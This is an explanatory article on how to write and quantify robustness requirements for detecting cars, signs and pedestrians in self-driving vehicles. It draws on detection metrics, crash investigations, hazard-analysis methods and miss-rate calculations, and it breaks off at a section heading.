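# Robustness requirements for recognising cars, signs and pedestrians in self-driving vehicles

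## What recognition software in a self-driving car does and how it goes wrong

Self-driving vehicles depend on software that recognises the cars, traffic signs and pedestrians around them. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to list objects with their types and positions, and the vehicle steers and brakes based on that list. Recognition gets harder when an object is partly hidden behind another or set against a busy background, and when rain, darkness, glare or dirt on the lens degrades the data. A robustness requirement states how reliably the software must work under such conditions. For example, it might require the software to find at least a given share of pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars at dusk, with no more than a given number of false alarms. Engineers write these requirements using terms from computer vision and vehicle safety, several of which have narrower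 meanings in those fields than in ordinary speech.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second. If a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of it, the car will reach her in a little over two seconds.

A camera records the pedestrian as a patch of coloured pixels, rich in detail but with no direct measure of distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, producing a sparse cloud of points on her body, each at a known distance. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. It gives a coarser outline but measures speed directly. A detector then turns the raw data into entries such as "pedestrian, at this position, confidence 0.82". Some vehicles run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the results afterwards. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026)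 describes a racing car that does this and corrects for the time detection takes. The correction also matters on ordinary streets, because the car in the example travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

The tracker links detections of the same person across successive frames to work out her speed and direction. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which extrapolates an object's position and corrects it with each new detection, so missing her in a single frame need not do harm. A prediction module forecasts her path over the next few seconds, the planner computes a safe path and speed for the car, and the control layer turns the plan into brake commands.

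*To New Beginnings*, a survey of perception software (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), points out a weakness of running these stages in sequence, which is that detection errors carry through to tracking and prediction. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the tracker has no detections to link and the planner computes a path through the place where the pedestrian is standing, so the car can hit them even if its brakes work perfectly.

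A growing number of systems replace the separate stages with an end-to-end model, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace this shift in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* and date Tesla's move to such a design to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in 2024. These models still have to respond to the woman on the road, but they need not produce a list of objects. Stratil and colleagues consider this a drawback for safety work because engineers lose an intermediate output they could check. Most of the measures below assume that the system produces a list of objects.

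### Why driving needs a detector

A classifier assigns a class to an image or to part of one. Given a tightly cropped picture of a stop sign, it returns "stop sign". A photograph of a street may contain three pedestrians, a dozen cars and a sign, so it has no single correct label, and the planner also needs each object's position. A detector finds the objects, classifies each one and marks its position with a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object in an image or a three-dimensional box around it in a lidar scan.

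Classifier tests use pictures that someone has already cropped around an object, so the scores leave out the worst failure a driving system can make, which is not detecting the object at all.

### Counting hits and misses

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The two hardly ever coincide to the pixel, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

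IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

where D is the detector's box and G the hand-drawn one. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a paper on safety measures for perception, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds. Take a hand-drawn box 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detected box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Under the 0.5 rule the detector has found the pedestrian. Under the 0.7 rule the same output counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false report.

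Once the rule is fixed, testers can count the detector's correct detections and errors. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 93 of them but also reports 10 that are not there.

- **Recall** is the share of real objects found: 93 / 100 = 93%.
- **Miss rate** is the remainder: 7%.
- A **false positive** is a reported object that is not there. The detector made 10.
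- **Precision** is the share of reports that are correct: 93 / (93 + 10) = 90%.

These figures hold for only one setting of the detector. The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards any box that scores below a threshold the developer chooses. The table shows how the count might change with the threshold (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is general).

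| Confidence threshold | Found, of 100 | Missed | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85 | 15 | 2 | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 10 | 93% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 40 | 97% | 71% |

A low detection threshold catches more pedestrians but also makes the car brake for shadows and litter bins, which annoys passengers and risks a collision from behind. Raising the threshold makes the ride smoother, but the detector misses more people. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn very little from a miss rate quoted without the matching number of false positives, because a detector could reach a miss rate near zero by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

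Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured this trade-off on CityPersons, a widely used collection of street photographs. They tested 44 detectors that they had trained on clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h. For each detector, they sought the threshold at which it missed the fewest of these pedestrians. At that setting, even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 "ghosts" per image, meaning false positives with no real pedestrian nearby. The count excludes boxes that were the wrong size or slightly out of place, which they consider less disruptive. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed at least one of these pedestrians with the threshold as low as 0.01.

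A car would not brake for every one of those false detections, because a tracker can drop one that appears in only a single frame. Feifel and colleagues worked with single images and leave open how much tracking helps. However, they chose each threshold on the same images they used for scoring, which probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

Researchers who compare detectors usually want one number that does not depend on a threshold, and the common choice is mean average precision (mAP). Its calculation starts by ranking all the detections of one class from most to least confident, then works down the list and notes precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose there are three real pedestrians and the ranked detections run: correct, correct, false, correct. Precision is still 100% when recall reaches two thirds,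 and 75% when the last pedestrian is found, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. Averaging over all classes gives mAP. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the suffixes that often follow the name: mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. (Pedestrian researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine fixed levels of false positives per image.)

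mAP scores are not always comparable. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that the KITTI driving benchmark samples the precision-recall curve at eleven points, while Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses all points for its own dataset. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that the matching rule also varies, with KITTI using box overlap and another benchmark, nuScenes, using distance.

A more serious problem with using mAP in a safety requirement is that it averages over thresholds, while a car on the road runs at one. It also gives every object of a class the same weight. Gamerdinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, whom the system must detect, with a vehicle 50 metres behind and driving the other way, which it could miss without affecting safety. Neither recall nor mAP shows whether the 7 people missed in the worked count were all far off on the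 pavement or included the woman at the kerb.

### Occlusion, clutter, corruption and domain shift

People tend to treat everything that makes recognition hard as one problem, and then mistake a test of one difficulty for a test of another. To avoid this, we need to distinguish four terms.

**Occlusion** occurs when something in front of an object hides part or all of it. Feifel and colleagues distinguish occlusion by the surroundings, such as a car or a hedge, from occlusion by other pedestrians in a crowd. Researchers usually measure occlusion by the visibility ratio, the share of the object's full bounding box that is visible. **Clutter** means objects and patterns around the target that make it harder to pick out without necessarily hiding it. **Corruption** is a degradation of the sensor data, such as noise, blur, fog or lost lidar points. Researchers often simulate it at graded strengths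 and measure how much worse recognition gets. **Domain shift** is a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

| | Car | Traffic sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A van hides the rear half of a car at a junction | A branch covers the lower half of a stop sign | A parked car hides a child up to the chest |
| Clutter | A grey car stands in a packed row of grey cars | A speed-limit sign hangs among shop signs | A man stands before a window full of mannequins |
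| Corruption | Fog thins out the lidar points that return from a car | Low sun bleaches the face of a sign in the image | Poor light leaves the image of a walker dark and grainy |
| Domain shift | A detector trained on American roads meets tiny Japanese cars | The same detector meets a stop sign in another script | A detector trained on summer footage meets people in long, hooded coats |

When an object is partly occluded, the sensor receives nothing from the hidden part, and later processing cannot recover the missing information. Clutter leaves the information about the object intact but surrounds it with other details that the software can confuse with it. Under domain shift, the image may be sharp and the object in full view, and a person might not notice anything difficult about it.

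Real weather combines corruption, occlusion and domain shift. Falling snow corrupts the camera image, snow stuck to a sign occludes it, and a snow-covered street is a domain shift for a detector trained in California. The boundaries between these categories are also partly a matter of convention. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) groups illumination with occlusion and clutter as properties of the scene and treats sensor limits separately, while benchmark makers often count darkness as a corruption. A requirement needs to cover each condition, whichever category it is put in, because a detector's success with fully visible pedestrians in simulated fog is no evidence that it can detect a child partly hidden behind a parked car.

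### Why learned detectors are sensitive to such conditions

Developers train a neural network to detect pedestrians by collecting images in which people have drawn a box round every pedestrian, then adjusting the network's internal values until its boxes match the hand-drawn ones. No one programs a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the network relies on whatever patterns were common in those images. If most of the pedestrians were upright, in daylight, with both legs in view, the network may rely heavily on legs and could miss a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by a parked car.

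Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a training set cannot serve as the full specification that the standard assumes. ISO 26262, which covers functional safety in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component must do and then verify the component against that specification. A training set is necessarily incomplete, may not represent what the car will meet, and may under-represent dangerous situations because these are often rare. The network can also learn details that merely happened to be in the training images.

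It is surprisingly hard to write a specification for recognising pedestrians. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which taken literally excludes someone in a wheelchair. Czarnecki and Salay propose a better definition, a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, but it is unclear whether this includes someone on the pavement who is about to step out. Even a perfect definition of the word would not describe how a pedestrian appears in the pixels of an image. Salay and colleagues suspect that the task may be inherently impossible to specify, and that categories of this kind need examples as well as rules. They do see a use for partial rules. For example, a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, so the system can reject a report of a taller one. Such rules remove some false positives but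 do not help find pedestrians the detector missed.

### Where the system may drive, and who is watching

Developers design each driving system to work only in certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists among these conditions limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. The ODD sets the scope of a robustness requirement. A robotaxi that operates only in dry weather must notice when rain begins and get safely off the road, so it needs to recognise pedestrians through heavy rain only until it has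 done so.

The requirement also depends on who is responsible for catching a mistake. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must continually monitor the road, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking may be present in vehicles at any level. At Levels 3 to 5, crash avoidance is part of the automated system itself.

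In a car with driver assistance, the driver can still see a pedestrian that the software misses. This gives the developer some room to set a high confidence threshold and avoid needless braking, though how much is debatable. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers become complacent and stop monitoring when they overestimate the system's abilities, and better systems make this more tempting. For example, Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised products that complete the entire trip in most cases, while the driver only watches and intervenes when needed.

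In automated driving, nobody is required to watch the road. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, but the prompt depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian at the kerb, it reports an empty road, which does not trigger a prompt.

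## Listing the conditions the software must cope with

A robustness requirement covers only the conditions it lists. If the list leaves out low sun, a detector can meet the requirement and still miss a pedestrian at sunset. Engineers compile the list by studying road crashes and by working systematically through everything that could make an object hard to detect, whether or not it has caused a crash.

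### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with one operator on board to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's recordings.

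| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Path predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
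| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. If the software had kept the label "pedestrian" from frame to frame, the system might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, even away from a crosswalk.

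When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless braking. It had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and a little over 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds, so an early and stable classification would have left room to stop.

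The crash is therefore good evidence of a classification failure, but several other things also had to go wrong. The prediction software threw away useful data, the braking rules delayed the response, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its newer software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but it made this claim already knowing the details of the crash.

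The Tempe crash adds to the list a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. The detector put a box around the woman more than five seconds before impact but never gave her the right class, so its score depends on whether testers count any box as a hit or require the right class. Testers also need to follow the label over the car's entire approach to an object, because scores from single images would not reveal how often the label changed.

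### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after four crash reports. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records this decision and narrows the suspected defect to a failure to detect the poor view and warn the driver.

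The case rests on nine crashes. In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on the consumer site CarComplaints.com, identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged. The investigation first covered about 2.4 million vehicles. It now covers 3,203,754, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which credits the news site Electrek for the figure.

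Tesla started work on an improved warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a recognition failure. The suspected defect is in the car's ability to detect when its visibility is poor, and a car could fail at that while still detecting the vehicle ahead. The clearest evidence about recognition comes from further crashes, beyond the original nine, that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses. In all of them, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The drivers' part is also unclear. They were supposed to be watching the road, but NHTSA's 2 July letter to Tesla,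 *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises the possibility that they did not know the system had reached its limits. The crashes do not give a failure rate either, because nobody has published how far these cars drove through fog or glare without incident.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the kind of figures that a robustness requirement should contain. It requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the level, such as the density of the fog. The agency also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust were used to train and test the warning software, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026.

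For this investigation, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness. This definition makes sense for a case about warnings, but an engineer who copied it into a robustness requirement would leave out two of the most common difficulties on the road. NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify some of its posts, including one stating that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". If Tesla means that literally, whiteouts belong on its list of conditions the software must cope with.

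### Stopped vehicles and comma.ai

Besides fog and glare, the software must cope with stationary cars in plain view. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells a device that owners fit to their cars to run openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane and puts the number of devices at about 30,000. In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026).

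Lambert quotes NHTSA's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This leaves open whether the detector missed the vehicles, or reported them and the planner braked too little or too late. In either case, the driver should have been ready to brake. The Toyota was running a version of openpilot that outsiders had modified, and investigators still have to establish which software was active in each crash. Infobae notes that comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control, so the company had already listed this condition.

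Other driver-assistance systems have had similar crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal collisions in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The list for any system that drives on fast roads should therefore include a stopped vehicle in the lane, even if we don't yet know whether detection, planning or attention failed in each crash.

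Crash records have large gaps, though. None of these cases resulted from a misread traffic sign, perhaps because a car can usually miss a speed limit sign without crashing. Records also depend on what companies notice and keep. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### CV-HAZOP

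Chemical engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, since they had to design against accidents that had not yet happened. They developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of a plant. For example, the team applies "more" to the pressure in a pipe by asking what would happen if the pressure rose too high. In 2015 Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP.

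CV-HAZOP divides the path of light into a source, a medium such as air, an object that reflects the light, and an observer, which is the camera with its lens and electronics. Each of these has properties, such as the brightness of the source or the transparency of the medium. The analyst combines every property with every guide word and asks what the combination could mean in a real scene.

| Where | Property | Guide word | What it could mean on the road |
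|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Brightness | More | Low sun shines straight into the camera |
| Light source | Number | As well as | Oncoming headlights add to the street lamps |
| Medium | Transparency | Less | Dust from a building site drifts across the road |
| Object | Completeness | Part of | A parked car hides a pedestrian's legs |
| Object | Surface | Other than | A polished tanker mirrors the street around it |
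| Object | Orientation | Reverse | A sign has twisted on its pole and shows its back |
| Observer | Lens transparency | Less | Mud covers a corner of the lens |
| Observer | Exposure time | More | The image smears as the car turns |

Some combinations make no sense and others duplicate one another, so the analyst leaves them out. Researchers have also used the list to choose image changes for experiments on human vision.

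The great advantage of such a list is that it prompts people to consider conditions they would otherwise have missed, like the twisted sign or the tanker. However, its entries are general, so someone still has to turn "less transparency" into fog of a stated density at a stated distance. The list also doesn't include how often each condition occurs. And because the method is about images, analysts must adapt it for other sensors. Lidar's light source is its own laser, for example, so a wet black coat that reflects little of the beam should have its own entry.

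### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, provides a way to identify which scenes in a long list of difficult ones are dangerous for a particular car. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Faults are the subject of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard. The Tempe crash is a clear example of a hazard without a fault, since the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

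The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that exposes a weakness in the system and so sets off a system reaction leading towards hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, the condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road, and the weakness was software that kept reclassifying her and discarding her tracking history. The hazardous behaviour was continuing at nearly full speed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver no longer watching the road because the system usually works.

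Whether something is a triggering condition depends on the vehicle. Low sun may blind a system that has only cameras, while a car with a working radar may still detect the vehicle ahead. Engineers therefore have to review the list whenever they change a sensor, and sometimes after a software update.

### From "city street, dusk, rain" to test conditions

Suppose a company wants its automated car to drive on city streets at dusk in the rain. It first has to set measurable limits for each of those terms. "City street" could mean roads with a limit of 50 km/h, parked cars and traffic in both directions. "Dusk" could run from 400 lux, roughly the light at a clear sunset, down to 3 lux, when street lamps provide most of the light. "Rain" could mean anything up to 8 mm an hour. Without such limits, one tester might test the car in drizzle at sunset and another in a downpour in near darkness, and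 both would report that they had tested the same operational design domain.

Next, the engineers list the conditions related to the light source, medium, object and observer for each class of object, and add any others they find in the crash records. The table shows one possible result, with illustrative distances and levels.

| | Object | Test condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | Steps out between parked vans 30 m ahead, with only the upper half visible | Object, part of |
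| 2 | Pedestrian | Crosses under a large umbrella that hides the head and shoulders | Object, part of |
| 3 | Pedestrian | Pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crossing | Tempe |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Stands in dark clothes beside an oncoming car with its headlights on | Light source, more |
| 5 | Car | Stands in the lane 60 m ahead with its lights off | Comma.ai and BlueCruise crashes |
| 6 | Car | Throws up spray that hides its lower half | Medium, less |
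| 7 | Car | Pulls out of a row of parked cars of the same colour | Object, as well as |
| 8 | Sign | Has a wet face that reflects the car's own headlights | Light source, more |
| 9 | Sign | Has its lower half behind a branch weighed down by rain | Object, part of |
| 10 | Sign | Hangs among brightly lit shop signs | Object, as well as |
| 11 | All | Seen with water drops covering a tenth of the lens | Observer, less |
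| 12 | All | Seen while the car turns, with an exposure of 1/50 second | Observer, more |
| 13 | None | An empty lane in which wet asphalt mirrors tail lights | Light source, as well as |

Each row needs enough detail for two teams to build the same test. In row 12, for example, a car turning at 30 degrees a second rotates 0.6 degrees during the exposure. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away spans just under one degree, so the smear covers more than half of the person's width. In row 1, testers need to specify the visibility ratio and how long the pedestrian stays half hidden.

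Row 13 contains no object to detect. Without it, a developer could pass the other twelve rows by lowering the confidence threshold so far that the car brakes for reflections.

### Conditions that combine

Testing each condition by itself, with everything else perfect, does not show how well the software copes with combinations, though people often assume it does. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in rain by day and 95% at dusk in dry weather. If the two difficulties acted independently, it would find about 90% at dusk in the rain. The true figure could be much lower because the difficulties interact. A few drops on the lens may do little harm at noon, but at dusk they scatter the light of oncoming headlights across the image, causing glare that neither separate test includes.

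Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. Twelve conditions that can each be present or absent make 4,096 combinations, before anyone varies the amount of rain or the distance. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. With twelve conditions, as few as seven carefully chosen scenes can include every pair in all four ways: both present, both absent, and each one without the other. However, running each scene once gives almost no information about how often the detector fails, and the scenes may miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Engineers should add combinations that share a physical cause, such as rain, darkness and headlights, by hand.

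### Conditions nobody listed

It is also a mistake to treat the list as complete. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The most troublesome are both hazardous and unknown. Developers can't write tests for scenarios they don't know about, so they have to search for them by driving, reviewing recordings and following up near misses, then add the ones they find to the list.

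A company can estimate how much its list of conditions is still missing. Suppose it records 400 difficult events on the road and sorts them into 60 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next difficult event will be of a kind not yet seen is about 12 divided by 400, or 3%. If this figure falls as the recordings grow, the list is probably getting closer to complete. The estimate applies only to driving like that in the recordings, so recordings from a summer in Phoenix would not show what winter in Oslo might add. It also does not account for severity, and the unseen kinds could include one that leads to a death.

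A more basic weakness is that the estimate counts only the events somebody noticed. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement and the car passes without incident, the car's log shows an empty pavement. To find such cases, developers can look for moments when one sensor reports an object and another does not, or have people check a random sample of ordinary footage. Checking a random sample is slow and expensive, but it can reveal objects that every sensor's software missed.

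## Deriving how reliable recognition must be

A list of test conditions doesn't specify how far away the software must recognise a pedestrian or how often it may fail. Czarnecki and Salay suggest that a requirement should include a detection range for each scenario, a limit on uncertainty and a limit on time. Engineers can derive the range from the car's braking distance. The two limits are harder to derive because one missed frame is usually safe, and engineers have to work out how many in a row would be unsafe.

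### Braking distance

The detector has to find a pedestrian while the car still has room to stop. For an automatic emergency stop, Feifel and colleagues calculate this distance as

d = 6 m + v² / (2μg) + v·t

where v is the speed in metres per second, μ the friction between tyres and road, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and t the processing time before the brakes act. The fixed 6 metres are a margin of 2 metres plus the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front.

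The calculation uses a speed of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), a friction of 0.3 (a slippery road) and a processing time of 0.4 seconds. Rounded up to whole metres, braking takes 12 metres and processing takes 4, so the total is 22 metres. In the Cityscapes street images that CityPersons uses, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels tall. Height in the image is roughly inversely proportional to distance, which gives approximate figures for other speeds and roads.

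| Speed | Road | Processing | Braking | Total, with the fixed 6 m | Pedestrian's height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Slippery (friction 0.3) | 4 m | 12 m | 22 m | 190 pixels |
| 50 km/h | Slippery (friction 0.3) | 6 m | 33 m | 45 m | about 93 pixels |
| 50 km/h | Dry (friction 0.7) | 6 m | 15 m | 27 m | about 155 pixels |

Going from 30 to 50 km/h on the slippery road nearly triples the braking term, which grows with the square of the speed. The detector must then find a pedestrian who is half as tall in the image and covers about a quarter as many pixels. A good score on pedestrians 190 pixels tall therefore doesn't establish that a car is safe at 50 km/h in winter. Benchmarks can also be stricter than necessary. The most common CityPersons test includes pedestrians as small as 50 pixels tall. By the same scaling, pedestrians of that size are more than 80 metres away,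 so the score depends partly on people the car has ample time to find later.

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. On a dry road the car needs 23 metres to stop, measured from its front, so the detector can miss her for at most 7 metres of travel, or half a second. On the slippery road the car needs 41 metres and would hit her even if the detector found her in the first frame. The car must therefore drive at about 40 km/h at most there, and the requirement needs to state that limit along with the detection range.

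The formula is optimistic in assuming that the brakes reach full force at once and that the road is level. The 0.4 seconds it allows for processing may also be too short if the system waits for several detections before braking. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during each extra frame.

### From missed frames to a crash

A detection range is of little use without a figure for how often the detector may miss an object within it, and safety cases often don't connect such figures with crashes. For example, *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes a safety case template with sample claims that crashes won't exceed 89 per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

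Salay and colleagues close this gap by working out, for each dangerous scenario, which sequences of errors would lead to a crash. For example, a car waiting to turn left may pull out in front of an oncoming car if its detector misses that car over several frames, but missing a car far down the road may do no harm.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, quantify such a scenario, in which a car approaches a stopped one at 40 km/h with a detector that processes ten frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine missed detections in a row. The planner then has no obstacle to brake for, and five more misses lead to a crash. The 14 frames last 1.4 seconds, in which the approaching car travels about 16 metres.

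The simplest way to estimate the chance of 14 misses in a row is to assume that the frames are independent, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, make this assumption for robots that work beside people:

P(collision) = (1 − recall)^m

where m is the number of frames the detector can process before contact. Suppose the detector misses 7% of objects per frame, the limit that the developers of SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system, set for theirs. The chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.07¹⁴, or about 7 in 10¹⁷. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as Salvi and colleagues assume, it would drive nearly 800 light years between crashes.

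### Misses that come in runs

That result is unrealistic because the frames of one encounter are not independent. At 40 km/h the car moves about a metre between frames, so a hedge that hides most of the stopped car in one frame hides most of it in the next. The detector receives almost the same image and is likely to make the same mistake. Mud on the lens and low sun have the same effect.

Suppose that in 1% of encounters something obstructs the view throughout, and the detector then misses the stopped car in 90% of frames. The chance of 14 misses in a row in such an encounter is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. Across all encounters, the chance is 0.23%, or about 1 in 440. If the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres, this failure would occur about once every 220 kilometres.

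The average miss rate barely shows the difference. The table keeps the miss rate at 7% for clear encounters and varies it for the 1% that are obstructed.

| Miss rate per frame when obstructed | Average miss rate over all frames | Encounters with 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No obstructed encounters | 7.0% | 7 in 10¹⁷ |
| 50% | 7.4% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 70% | 7.6% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 1 in 440 |
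| 100% | 7.9% | 1 in 100 |

On these assumptions, the detector with an average miss rate of 7.8% fails in thousands of times as many encounters as the one with 7.4%, though a buyer comparing those averages would probably consider the two equal. Even the failure rate of 1 in 440 may be too low, because it assumes that misses in different frames of an obstructed encounter are independent. If the detector instead missed the car in every frame of 90% of obstructed encounters and in no frame of the rest, it would fail in about 1 in 110 encounters overall.

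Salvi and colleagues tested a widely used detector, YOLOv5, on pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They excluded two groups of conditions in which it proved unreliable, one of them dark city streets with little contrast. In the remaining conditions, and with an allowance for sampling error, it still missed a relevant car ahead in about 23% of images. They cautiously assumed that every such miss causes a crash, which gives roughly one crash every 2 kilometres. Assuming instead that a failure takes 14 independent misses gives about one failure in 770 million encounters. The true rate must lie between these extremes, but testers need continuous recordings of whole approaches to find it, because separate images can't show where it lies.

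The independence assumption also makes a faster detector look better than it is. In the formula, doubling the frame rate doubles m, so a chance of 7 in 10¹⁷ shrinks to about 5 in 10³³. But a van that blocks the view for a second blocks it in every frame of that second, whether there are ten or twenty. Faster processing still helps by shortening the delay before the brakes act.

### How long a gap the car can tolerate

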